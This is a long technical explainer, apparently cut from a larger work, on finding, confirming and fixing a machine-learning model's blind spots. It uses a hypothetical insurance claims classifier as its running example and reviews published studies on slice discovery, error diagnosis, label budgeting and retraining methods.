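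| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | False slices, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot themselves, and Barlow uses a decision tree. The false slices were rare partly because the models were almost always right outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so few scattered errors could mislead a search. The team could not calculate the rate of false slices for photographs, because those models may have had other, unknown blind spots.

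All the methods found fewer blind spots when a model had several, and a common failure was to merge two into one slice. If a suspected slice of claims seems to have two themes, the team should test each theme separately.

Descriptions written by a program can be even less reliable. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) collected new photographs to match captions that Domino had generated for a strong image classifier. A third of the captions from one version of Domino and 62% from another made no sense or described the wrong object. The classifier failed on 7–9% of the photographs matching the remaining captions, compared with 1.3% of ordinary photographs of the same objects. It failed on 28% of photographs matching descriptions that people had refined by repeatedly testing them on new photographs.

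Later work partly addresses these criticisms. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats slice discovery as a source of guesses and offers a tool that collects all the cases matching a description so a team can test them. *HiBug2* (2025) cites Johnson and colleagues on how differently people define the same group. It also reports that fixing one slice improved others that overlapped with it, so two confirmed slices may be the same problem. Konforti and colleagues still rank slices partly by how similar their members are, a measure similar to the one that failed to predict correct descriptions. They also consider whether the model makes the same mistake throughout the slice, which Johnson and colleagues did not test.

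The claims team should therefore test the description rather than the original cluster. Two or three people should describe the slice separately, then agree on a wording. They should then draw a random sample from all claims that fit that wording, including those whose outputs reviewers would accept.

### Drawing more reviews before acting

Retesting suspected blind spots on new cases can remove most false findings. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used language models to look for patterns in the behavior of other models, and between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Retesting the patterns on new queries reduced that share to about 10%, their target, but yielded 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries.

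A team with a suspected but unconfirmed slice should therefore review more of it before collecting training data or retraining:

1. Write down the description, the number of new reviews and the number of overrides that would confirm the slice.
2. Draw the new claims at random from all unreviewed claims that fit the description.
3. Leave the claims that raised the suspicion out of the count.
4. Treat the slice as real if the new overrides reach the number set in advance. Otherwise, drop it if the Wilson interval excludes any difference large enough to matter, and record it as undecided if it doesn't.

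The team might review 50 new claims from the small town and require at least six overrides before treating the blind spot as real. The chance of reaching six is 4% if the true override rate is 5%, and 95% if it is 20%. A team that tests several suspected slices together should raise the requirement with a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

An undecided slice needs another round of reviews, but repeating an ordinary test until it passes would eventually confirm almost anything. Madras and colleagues use e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no real pattern, so a large value is evidence of one. A p-value can be converted with

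e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where the team chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, the new policy type's p-value of 0.00003 becomes about 91. Reporting a single slice out of 200 at a 10% false discovery rate requires 200 / 0.10 = 2,000, so one month would not be enough by this stricter standard. But e-values from separate rounds can be multiplied, and a second month with the same result would bring the total to about 8,300.

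At three minutes each, 50 extra reviews take two and a half hours, which is little time compared with retraining on the wrong slice. If the model errs as often on this slice as on the new policy type, reviewers will also catch about ten errors before they reach customers.

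## Finding the cause and deciding what to fix first

A confirmed blind spot shows the team where the model fails, but not why. The model might get 30% of the new-policy claims wrong because it saw few of them in training, because staff labeled the early ones wrongly, or because the form leaves out a fact that decides the category. More training examples would help in the first case but not in the third.

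A model's wrong label is a poor guide to the cause of the error. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) includes a network that classifies which way an eye is looking. Some of the images it wrongly labeled "top center" showed a gaze close to the border between two categories. Others showed an eye looking at the middle center, which the network had never learned to detect. It labeled other middle-center images "top left". Sorting errors only by the wrong label would therefore group errors with different causes and separate errors with the same cause.

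| Cause | Test | Remedy | Retrain the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Plot the error rate against the amount of slice data | Collect more examples | Yes |
| Wrong or inconsistent past labels | Have experts relabel a sample | Correct the labels | Yes |
| Information the model never receives | Have people answer from the model's inputs alone | Add the missing information | Only after adding it |
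| A fault in another component | Correct one component's output at a time | Repair that component | Usually not |
| A changed rule | Compare error rates before and after the change | Relabel or remove old examples | Yes |
| An unclear rule | Check whether careful reviewers disagree | Settle the rule | Perhaps, afterwards |

### Testing for each cause

The quickest check for scarcity is to count the slice's training examples. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which looks for descriptions that image generators handle badly, attributes a failure to scarcity when the failing combination is much rarer in the training data than the average comparable combination. It also notes that adding data may not fully solve the problem. A stronger test is to retrain with increasing amounts of slice data and see whether the error rate keeps falling.

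More data may not reduce a model's error on a group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides that error into variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from the particular examples the model learned from, and shrinks as examples are added. Bias comes from a model too simple to fit the group, and reducing it takes a more flexible model. Noise remains because the inputs don't fully determine the answer, and reducing it takes more information about each case.

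Chen and colleagues found a possible case of missing information in a model that used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among executives and managers who earned that much, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. In other occupations, the rates were much closer, at 54% and 46%. They suggest that the recorded facts may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories could help.

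To check past labels, experts relabel a random sample of the slice's training examples without seeing the original labels. If they change 25 of 100, the true share of wrong labels in the slice is probably between 18% and 34%. The team should also relabel some ordinary claims, because a high rate there would mean the problem isn't specific to the slice. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes a method that estimates how each training example affects the model's loss on the slice and lists those that increase it most. These examples are good candidates for relabeling, but the team can't use them to estimate how common wrong labels are, because the method selects them by their effect on the loss rather than at random.

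To test whether missing information is causing the errors, an expert can do the task with only the model's inputs. Suppose an expert sorts 50 new-policy claims using only the form and the policy type. If the expert gets 48 right, the inputs are sufficient. If the expert gets only 35 right, matching the model's 70% accuracy, missing information probably explains most of the errors. The expert should know the policy's rules, because a model can learn those from examples. But a model can't learn what one claimant said on the phone, just as the driving agent described earlier couldn't learn to react to ambulances it couldn't detect.

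Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test for missing information using decisions and outcomes already on record:

1. Pair cases whose recorded inputs are as similar as possible.
2. Swap the experts' two decisions within each pair with a probability of one half.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the swapped decisions are at least as accurate as the real ones.

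If the swapped decisions rarely do as well as the original ones, the experts are probably using information that the inputs don't contain. For example, suppose there are ten pairs of claims, and the two claims in each pair have identical inputs, but one is a flood and the other is water damage. A reviewer who guesses which claim in each pair is the flood will be right on five pairs on average, and on nine or more only 1.1% of the time.

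Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors' decisions about whom to admit contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. To use this test, the claims team needs someone other than the reviewer to decide the right category, because reviewers will always agree with their own corrections.

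### Faults in other components

Many models depend on other programs, and an error may come from any of them. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for the things it detects, a language model turns them into possible captions, and a ranking step picks one. The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one component, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the new captions.

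| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking step | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers expected that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the ranking step helped more. Some corrections made the captions worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the word list, the share of satisfactory captions fell to 57.1%, partly because the language model couldn't form sensible sentences from the corrected words. All the corrections for 1,000 photographs cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with rebuilding the wrong component. But the workers' corrections simulated perfect components, so a real repair would probably improve the captions less.

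The insurance company could run the same test on handwritten claims, if a separate program turns the handwriting into text before it reaches the claims model. Suppose someone types out 200 of these claims and the model's errors on them fall from 16 to 6. The text program is then responsible for about ten of the 16 errors, so improving it could remove at most about 62% of the 16. The company should therefore work on the text program before retraining the claims model.

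### Changed and unclear rules

If a rule has changed, the error rate should rise when the new rule takes effect, but it can also rise because more difficult cases arrive. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for distinguishing these explanations. SHIFT tests whether the model has become much worse on any sufficiently large subgroup because the mix of cases changed, or because the right answers for similar cases did. It then searches for recorded variables that could explain the change, and a person checks the candidates.

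The basic calculation is simple. Suppose that before January, 75% of claims for burst pipes included photographs. The model was wrong on 4% of those and 12% of the others, or 6% overall. Since January, only half have included photographs, and the error rates are 14% and 22%, or 18% overall. With the new mix but the old error rates, the overall rate would be

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%

The mix therefore explains 2 of the 12 added points. The other 10 came from a change that affected claims with and without photographs. A new rule may be the cause, but if the company also installed a new model in January, the team should run the old model on the recent claims before attributing the increase to the rule. If the rule did change, the old training labels are now wrong, and adding new examples without correcting or removing the old ones would train the model on contradictory labels.

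When a rule is unclear, each reviewer decides similar cases the same way, but reviewers disagree with one another. Training on their decisions would teach the model conflicting versions of the rule. Once someone with authority settles the rule, some of the model's apparent errors may turn out to be correct, because the model was already following the version the company chose.

The team can check dates and disagreements first, because both are already in its records, and run retraining experiments last. Suppose the error rate on the new policy type has been near 30% since the policy was introduced, experts agree with one another and with the training labels, and one of them sorts 48 of 50 claims correctly from the model's inputs. The forms are typed, so the text program isn't causing the errors. The most likely cause is then a shortage of training examples for that policy type. If adding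 examples doesn't help, the cause may be the model. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) likewise recommends inspecting groups of errors before retraining, and changing the network if retraining doesn't improve it enough.

### NVIDIA's NVInfo assistant

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to trace user complaints about NVInfo to their causes and retrain the components responsible. NVInfo is an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's employees, about 800 of whom use it each week. A router sends each question to one of several specialized parts of the system, which cover subjects such as finance or holidays. Other components rephrase the question for a search, retrieve and rank documents, and write an answer with citations.

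Over three months, the team collected 1,224 ratings, 729 positive and 495 negative. The paper describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a talk about the same project, *Effective AI Agents Need Data Flywheels, Not The Next Biggest LLM* (Arunagiri, 2025), describes a feedback form sent around the company. In either case, employees chose whether to respond, so the ratings aren't a random sample of questions.

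The paper divides the negative ratings as follows:

| Cause | Negative ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 26 | 5.25% |
| Rephrasing | about 16 | 3.2% |
| Everything else | 453 | 91.5% |

In a typical routing error, the system sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays instead of the part that handles company policies. In a typical rephrasing error, it expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services".

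The counts of routing and rephrasing errors are both uncertain. A language model flagged 140 of the negative ratings as routing errors and experts confirmed only 32, but the paper's table lists 26 without explanation. The paper also reports that the language model detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, the same as the share of its flags that the experts rejected. The researchers found ten rephrasing errors in the 250 negative ratings they read, which would suggest about 20 in all 495, not 16. Those 250 came mainly from questions to one part of the system, so the rate may not apply to the other parts.

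The researchers found that some kinds of question were rare in the routing data and attributed routing errors to this scarcity. They then retrained a smaller model for each task:

| Task | Old model (70 billion parameters) | Retrained model (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Routing time | 0.26 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Rephrasing accuracy | 73.8% | 77.5% |
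| Rephrasing time | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

Retraining raised the small router's accuracy from 14% to 96%, the same as the old router's. The company gained a smaller and faster router, which according to Arunagiri was the aim.

The routing test also reveals little about whether the new router fixes the errors that prompted the work. The researchers combined 729 original examples with the 32 corrections, removed duplicates, and kept 40% of the remaining 685 for testing. Since 729 is also the number of positive ratings, the original examples were probably questions the old router had handled well. If the old router was right on all 729 and wrong on the 32, it would score 95.8% on the combined set. So a new router could score 96% and still get every corrected question wrong. The paper shows that the Canadian vacation question now goes to the right place but gives no separate accuracy for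 the corrected questions.

Rephrasing accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on a test set of about 500 artificial examples. A larger language model wrote both the test and training examples from four real errors, so the result may not carry over to employees' own questions. Even on the artificial examples, a difference this size could be due to chance, unless the two models mostly failed on the same ones.

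The paper doesn't report whether complaints fell after the new models went into use. Neither does the peer-reviewed version that Shukla and colleagues published in 2026, which adds a section on limitations but no new results. NVInfo is therefore a good example of using feedback to build cheaper components, but not evidence that retraining on users' complaints reduced them.

### Fixing what is tractable or what is common

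Fixing every routing and rephrasing error would have removed only about 42 of the 495 negative ratings. Removing one in ten of the other 453 would have reduced the total slightly more. Shukla and colleagues list possible causes for those 453, such as poor retrieval and invented answers, but don't count how often each occurred. They acknowledge that retrieval, ranking and answer writing need more work.

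Starting with the two smaller categories was still reasonable. Each error belonged to a known component, and an expert could supply the right answer. When a question goes to the wrong part of the system, later steps can't easily correct the mistake. The new models were also about a second faster in total, which helps all users if the average response takes 12 seconds. The other 453 ratings probably had many causes, and some may have come from users who disliked a correct answer.

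But a category can look hard to fix just because nobody has examined it. Reading a random 100 of the 453, at three minutes each, would have taken five hours. If 30 of them had involved missing documents, the team would have found a problem affecting about 136 ratings, more than three times as many as routing and rephrasing together. A team should at least read a sample like this before deciding that the common errors are too hard to fix.

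### A rule for ranking the fixes

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), which introduced Barlow, measures each group of cases by its error rate and by its share of all errors. Ideally, both are high, as they are for the new policy type. These measures leave out how much the errors cost and how many of them anyone can fix, so a team that has to choose needs a broader rule:

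priority = (cases per month × error rate × cost per error × share expected to be fixed) / cost of the fix

The result is the monthly saving for each dollar spent. A priority of 0.5 means that the fix pays for itself in two months.

Suppose the insurer expects to fix half of the new-policy errors by collecting data and retraining, for $30,000. Better text recognition would fix half of the handwriting errors for $10,000. General retraining would fix a tenth of the scattered errors on ordinary claims for $40,000. The table compares two cases. In the first, every error costs $100. In the second, errors on the new policy type cost $400 instead, perhaps because they lead to wrong payments.

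| Kind of claim | Errors a month | Share fixed | Cost of fix | Priority, all errors $100 | Priority, new-policy errors $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy type | 300 | 50% | $30,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Handwritten | 160 | 50% | $10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary | 340 | 10% | $40,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Fixing handwriting comes first if every error costs the same, even though the new policy type has nearly twice as many errors. If a new-policy error costs $400, the new policy type comes first by a wide margin. The order changes at $160, so the team only needs to know whether a new-policy error costs more than 1.6 times as much as a handwriting error. Both fixes pay for themselves within two months even at $100 per error, so the order matters only if the company can't do both at once.

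Existing reviews can also change the order of fixes. In the month with 2,950 reviews, reviewers caught about 67 of the 160 handwriting errors but only about 10 of the 300 on the new policy type. If a caught error costs almost nothing, the priorities at $100 become 0.46 for handwriting and 0.48 for the new policy type. The team should count the errors that remain after review, and include reviewers' time if a fix would save it.

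The share of errors a fix is expected to remove is usually the least certain number, and the team proposing the fix has a reason to be optimistic about it. The tests for causes can set an upper limit on this share. Typing out the handwritten claims showed that better text recognition could fix at most 62% of those errors, so an estimate of 50% is already ambitious. When the cause is unknown, the share is mostly a guess, and a few hours of diagnosis may be more useful than any of the fixes.

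### Small groups and severe harm

Because the rule multiplies by the number of cases, small groups tend to rank last. Suppose 20 claims a month come from families whose homes are no longer fit to live in, and the model gets 30% of them, or six, wrong. If a $15,000 fix would remove half of those errors, its priority at $100 per error is 0.02. Each error would have to cost $4,000 for this fix to rank equal to handwriting in the table.

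The real cost may well be that high, but the company might not see it, because much of the harm falls on the family that spends three extra weeks in a hotel or can't afford one. If the cost per error includes only the company's expenses, the ranking will put errors that are expensive for the company above errors that are worse for customers.

The same conflict arises in medicine. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in the hospital. Among patients with cancer, its error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, some of which made up less than 4% of all patients. Chen and colleagues argue that where errors are this serious, it is often worth paying for more data or additional measurements, rather than equalizing error rates by making the model less accurate for some groups.

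A company can set an error limit that overrides the ranking. For example, it might decide that no group facing severe harm may have an error rate above 5%, however few cases the group contains. The company would then work on any group above the limit first and use the ranking for the rest. People who deal with the affected customers should help decide which harms count as severe, since the claims records may not show them.

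Human review can catch these errors before a better model is ready, and even before the blind spot is confirmed. One person can review all 20 claims in about an hour a month, so little time is lost if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. At the 70% sensitivity assumed earlier, reviewers would still miss about two of the six errors, so these claims should go to someone who works out the category without seeing the model's answer.

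## Collecting data and retraining for the chosen slices

The checks on causes suggested that the model was trained on too few examples of the new policy type. If so, the claims team has to decide how many examples to buy for each kind of claim, where to get them and how to train on them.

### How many labels each slice should get

A learning curve shows how a model's error rate falls as its training data grows. On many tasks the fall roughly follows a power law:

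error rate = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples in the slice, and b measures how much additional examples help. If b is 0.4, doubling the examples cuts the error rate by about 24%. When the team adds d labeled examples to a slice, its monthly errors become

errors now × ((n + d) / n)^(−b)

Suppose the insurer's training set has the sizes and exponents in this table.

| Kind of claim | Training examples | b | Errors a month | Errors removed by the first label | Errors removed by 1,000 labels |
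|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy type | 200 | 0.4 | 300 | 0.6 | 153 |
| Handwritten | 4,000 | 0.3 | 160 | 0.012 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 50,000 | 0.3 | 340 | 0.002 | 2 |

For the new policy type, 1,000 more labels give six times as many training examples and remove 300 × (1 − 6^(−0.4)), or about 153 errors a month. That is about half of the total, as the earlier ranking of fixes assumed. If the team follows the model's confidence and spends the whole budget on handwritten claims, it removes about 10. If it divides the labels in proportion to traffic, with 850 for ordinary claims, 100 for handwriting and 50 for the new policy type, it removes about 28, nearly 26 of them from the 50 new-policy labels. Dividing the labels equally among the three groups would remove about 102.

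The returns diminish quickly. The first 200 new-policy labels remove about 73 errors a month, while the second 1,000 would remove only about 32. The team should switch to another slice once a label there would remove more errors per dollar. If all labels cost the same, handwriting labels become the better purchase after about 3,100 new-policy labels, when the error rate on the new policy type is just under 10%.

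The exponent b has to come from experiments. If a model trained with only 100 of the 200 new-policy examples gets 39.6% of these claims wrong, and one trained with all 200 gets 30% wrong, then

b = ln(39.6 / 30) / ln(200 / 100) = 0.4

An estimate of b from two points is unreliable, but this decision doesn't require much precision. Even if b were 0.2, the 1,000 labels would remove about 90 errors, nine times as many as 1,000 handwriting labels would.

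Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, turn this reasoning into a procedure:

1. Train the model on random subsets of the data, of ten different sizes, and measure its loss on each slice with separate validation cases. They used 500 validation cases per slice.
2. Fit a power-law curve to each slice, giving more weight to the larger subsets because small ones produce erratic results. Draw several curves and average them.
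3. Choose the number of new examples dᵢ for each slice i that minimizes

   Σ Lᵢ(nᵢ + dᵢ) + λ × Σ max(0, Lᵢ(nᵢ + dᵢ) / A − 1)

   while the total cost, Σ cᵢdᵢ, equals the budget.
4. Buy some of the data, fit the curves again and repeat until the budget runs out.

Lᵢ is the loss that the curve predicts for slice i, A is the average loss, and cᵢ is the cost of one example. The second sum penalizes slices that do worse than average, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The first sum weights all slices equally, so a team that wants to remove as many errors as possible should multiply each of its terms by the slice's number of cases per month.

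Step 4 is necessary because adding data for one slice can change the results on others. When Tae and Whang added only photographs of white men to a set of faces, the loss rose for most other groups but fell for white women, whose photographs were similar. Collecting data in batches also corrects inaccurate early curves. One test started with 200 photographs of each of ten kinds of clothing and added 6,000 more. Adding them in a single round reduced the loss from 0.423 to 0.327, while adding them over four rounds reduced it to 0.302. The four rounds added 1,701 photographs of one kind of clothing and none of another.

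With the same budget, Slice Tuner did better than an equal split across slices on all four datasets tested. The gains in overall loss were modest. With 3,000 new clothing photographs, the loss was 0.341 instead of 0.355, and the average gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss was 0.173 instead of 0.230. On a mixture of clothing and handwritten digits, an equal split needed 15–100% more data to reach the same loss. The advantage is larger in the claims example because the new policy type starts with so little data.

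The curves were also useful when they were unreliable. Starting with only 30 photographs of each kind of clothing and adding 500 more, Slice Tuner reached a loss of 0.475, compared with 0.508 when the 500 were split equally among the kinds.

### When the curve is flat

If the curve is flat, buying more labels will hardly help. With b at 0.05 instead of 0.4, 1,000 new-policy labels would remove about 26 errors a month instead of 153. The team should then return to the other possible causes and rely on human review in the meantime.

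A curve can also fall at first and then level off at a floor c:

error rate = a × n^(−b) + c

Suppose missing information accounts for 20 points of the 30% error rate on the new policy type. More labels can reduce only the other 10 points, so 1,000 of them would remove about 51 errors. A small slice rarely has enough data to estimate its floor, the error rate that more labels can't reduce. Tae and Whang note that the curve without a floor fits better in that situation, but its forecasts may be too optimistic. Buying labels in batches limits the money wasted, because the team can stop if an early batch reduces errors by less than forecast.

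### Where the new examples come from

The most direct source of training data is real traffic. The team randomly samples claims that fit the slice's description and has someone label all of them, whether or not the model's output looks wrong. Only 1,000 claims of the new policy type arrive each month, and some must stay in the holdout set, so collecting 1,000 for training will take more than a month.

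The labels should not come from ordinary review, because reviewers with the sensitivity and false override rate assumed earlier leave about 10% of new-policy claims with a wrong category. An expert who works out each category without seeing the model's output would give cleaner labels. This costs more per claim, but by the earlier calculation, 333 new-policy labels at three times the price would still remove about 97 errors.

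The sample should also cover a long enough period. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, trained models to recognize how news articles portray a named person or organization. For articles in Serbian, Croatian and related languages, a model trained on the oldest fifth of the data scored 49.5 points, while one trained on a random fifth scored 75.4 on the same test. The first claims under a new policy may be similarly unrepresentative, for example if they all follow the same storm.

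When a slice has no simple field to search by, a rule can pick out likely errors. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a deployed system that marks the grammar concepts in sentences. To choose a second batch of 50,000 groups of real examples, the developers looked for sentences with an unusual number of marks per word or with marks that covered too little of the text. This method needs no reviewers, but it finds only errors that affect measures like these. A similar rule for insurance claims could miss a flood that the model has filed as water damage, because it looks like any other finished claim.

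Corrected outputs are the easiest training data to collect because reviewers have already produced them, but a rarely reviewed slice has few of them. The month's 2,950 reviews produced only 11 overrides on the new policy type.

When real examples are scarce, the team can add synthetic ones. A language model could write claims from the text of the new policy, and an expert could check the category of each. Letting the language model choose the category as well is risky, because it may misapply the policy in the same way the claims model does. Synthetic claims also tend to be tidier and more alike than real ones, so 1,000 of them may help far less than 1,000 real claims would. The team should measure success only on real claims.

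*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* divides its 90,000 synthetic sentences into three equal parts: sentence patterns drawn evenly from real use, common patterns in which learners make many mistakes, and patterns that contain rare grammar concepts. Keeping one part general reduces the risk that the model learns only unusual cases, but no comparison shows that equal thirds work best.

### Why overrides alone distort the model

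Suppose the model labels 500 new-policy claims "water damage" each month, and 300 of these are really floods. If reviewers catch every error, they produce 300 overrides, all with the corrected label "flood". A model trained only on these overrides can fit them perfectly by always predicting "flood". It would then mislabel the 200 real water damage claims and many ordinary claims.

Any set of overrides has the same distortion. If reviewers make no mistakes, the set contains no case where the old model was right, although it is right on 96% of all claims. Training on these cases alone teaches the model that its old answer is always wrong. If reviewers do make mistakes, some of the overrides are also unjustified, including more than half of those on ordinary claims in the example.

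Accepted outputs therefore belong in the training data, at roughly the rate they occur in the slice. A random sample includes them automatically. They need checking too, because about 5 of the 39 new-policy outputs that reviewers accepted were wrong.

Examples from other slices, including older ones, also have to stay in the training data, because all slices share the same network and training on one kind of case changes weights that other kinds depend on. If the error rate on ordinary claims rose from 2% to 2.9%, the 153 additional errors would cancel the whole expected gain on the new policy type. Airbnb also got better results from mixing old and new labels than from training on new ones alone. The insurer can retrain on all 55,200 examples or, if that is too expensive, add a random selection of older claims to each batch of new ones. It should first remove or relabel any old claims whose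 category has changed under current rules.

### Ways to train on the new examples

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all N examples:

(1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ

With this objective, a slice's influence depends on its share of the training data. The new policy type makes up 5% of the insurer's claims but only 0.4% of the training examples. Adding 1,000 examples of that type raises its share of the training data to 2.2%.

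**Reweighting** multiplies each example's loss by a weight wᵢ:

Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

To give the new policy type 5% of the total weight, each of its original 200 examples would need a weight of about 14. With 1,200 examples, a weight of 2.4 is enough. Large weights on few examples make the model more likely to memorize them, so weighting is a poor substitute for new data. Weighting works better when the slice already has a fair number of varied examples, like the hidden bicycles in the GH-ESD experiment described earlier. It also changes the model's confidence, so the team should recalibrate it afterwards.

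**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimize over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses after each step. The team doesn't have to choose the weights, but it must know which group every training example belongs to. The method keeps raising the worst group's weight even if that group can't improve. If the new policy type's curve were flat because of missing information, group DRO would reduce accuracy on other claims without improving accuracy on that type.

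**Just Train Twice**, a method from 2021, doesn't need group labels for the training examples. It trains a first model briefly, lists the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples:

Σ over all examples ℓᵢ + (k − 1) × Σ over the first model's errors ℓᵢ

Here k is the weight given to each error, such as 20. If the first model made errors on the training data at the monthly rates, the list would contain about 1,000 ordinary claims, 320 handwritten ones and 60 of the new policy type. The new policy type would get 4% of the extra weight, more than ten times its share of the training data, but most of the weight would go to scattered errors on ordinary claims. Many of those errors could come from wrong labels, which the method would give more weight instead of removing. A team that has already found and described its blind spot can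 target it more precisely.

**Retraining only the last layer** takes little time and needs few examples because the rest of the network stays the same. The earlier layers turn each claim into a list of features, and the last layer combines these into a category. The team trains a new last layer on a set in which the slices are balanced. This can work well when the network already represents the right features but weights them wrongly. Kim and colleagues used a version of this method, retraining the last two layers of their face classifier. If the features don't capture the wording about flood cover at all, a new last layer can't recover it, and the team has to train more of the network.

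**Fine-tuning on corrections** continues training the existing model to produce the corrected outputs. For text, the objective is

−Σ log P(corrected output | input)

The team should first remove edits that depend on information the model never received, because Jeong and colleagues' models learned to invent details from such edits.

**Preference training** uses the rejected output as well as the correction. In direct preference optimization, a widely used version, the loss for each pair is

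−log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

y⁺ is the correction and y⁻ is the rejected output, while p₀ and p are the probabilities that the old and new models assign to each. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model may move from the old one. The loss falls when the correction gains probability relative to the rejected output.

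That wording matters because the correct answer can become less likely while the loss improves. Suppose the old model gives "water damage" a probability of 96.4% and the correct answer, "flood", 3%. With β at 0.1, a new model that gives "water damage" 40% and "flood" 55% has a loss of 0.52. One that gives "water damage" 0.2% and "flood" 2% has a lower loss, 0.45, even though it puts nearly all its probability on other wrong answers. Adding the fine-tuning objective to the loss guards against this. Preference training is mainly useful for written outputs, where several answers may be acceptable and an edit shows which one a reviewer prefers. A claim usually has one right category, so the insurer can train on the correct label directly.

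The team could also leave the model unchanged and send the difficult cases to another one, though the second model won't necessarily do better on them. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on Slovenian news. The 216 predictions with the lowest confidence contained 90 errors. Replacing all 216 with a second model's answers fixed 24 errors and introduced 59. A language model that saw the first model's answer fixed 11 and introduced 9. Correcting all 90 errors would have raised the score by 9.14 points, but the best of these options raised it by only 0.90, which could be due to chance.

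### Describing a failure in words

Group DRO and last-layer retraining usually need a group label for every example. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, replace those labels with a short description from a person. Their system works with image classifiers:

1. The person sees images of one class, separated into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
2. The person completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."
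3. A program scores how well each image matches the description, using CLIP, a network that compares images with text. It shows the person how well the description separates errors from correct outputs, so the person can try another wording.
4. The program divides that class's training images into those that match and those that don't, and retrains the last layer to minimize the higher of the two groups' losses.

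Lee and colleagues tested this with 26 non-experts. They used two datasets with known misleading correlations, the birds photographed over land or water and the CelebA photographs sorted by hair color. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table shows accuracy for the worst group and for all images.

| Method | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Hair color, worst group | Hair color, average |
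|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Equal weight for each class | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Last layer, balanced groups | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

A few minutes of description therefore achieved much of what full group labels did on hair color, but less on birds. However, the participants' figures use each person's best description, chosen by its accuracy on the worst group. A team that doesn't know the true groups couldn't make that choice. Average accuracy on birds also fell by 12 points, which would be unacceptable for an insurer whose ordinary claims make up 85% of its work.

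On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Lee and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and found 31 groups that the model handled badly, such as sliding doors on cars. They retrained the model on the same images with different weights, which raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. They found the groups and measured the improvement on the same validation images, which may exaggerate the improvement somewhat. When they instead used keywords from an automatic method on several classes, accuracy on the groups defined by those keywords fell slightly after retraining, from 45.2% to 44.3%.

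A claims reviewer could complete a similar sentence, such as "The model is often wrong on claims where the policy covers floods separately." The program would still need enough training examples that match this description. Reweighting can correct a misleading pattern, but 200 new-policy claims may not cover every situation the model has to learn.

### Correcting the first error in a failed run

When a model carries out a task in many steps, one early mistake can cause all the later ones. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by the SeerRay team, describes how the developers of an agent that operates phone apps turned its failures into training data. The failures came from automated tests, trial releases, and production logs with personal details removed.

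An annotator replays a failed run and finds the first key error, such as a tap that opens the wrong page. They record the right action, the type of error and a short reason, but don't correct the later steps because most of them follow from the first mistake. The model then learns to take the corrected action in that situation. The claims team could do the same if its model first identified the policy and then chose a category. When the policy is wrong, correcting only the category would teach the model to match the right category to the wrong policy.

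The agent also needs examples of how to recover once it has gone wrong, which correcting the first error doesn't provide. To create them, a stronger "teacher" model scores each step as the agent works. If the scores stay low for several steps, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps, brings the task back on course and returns control. The wrong steps stay in the history, so the agent can learn to recognize the situation and imitate the recovery.

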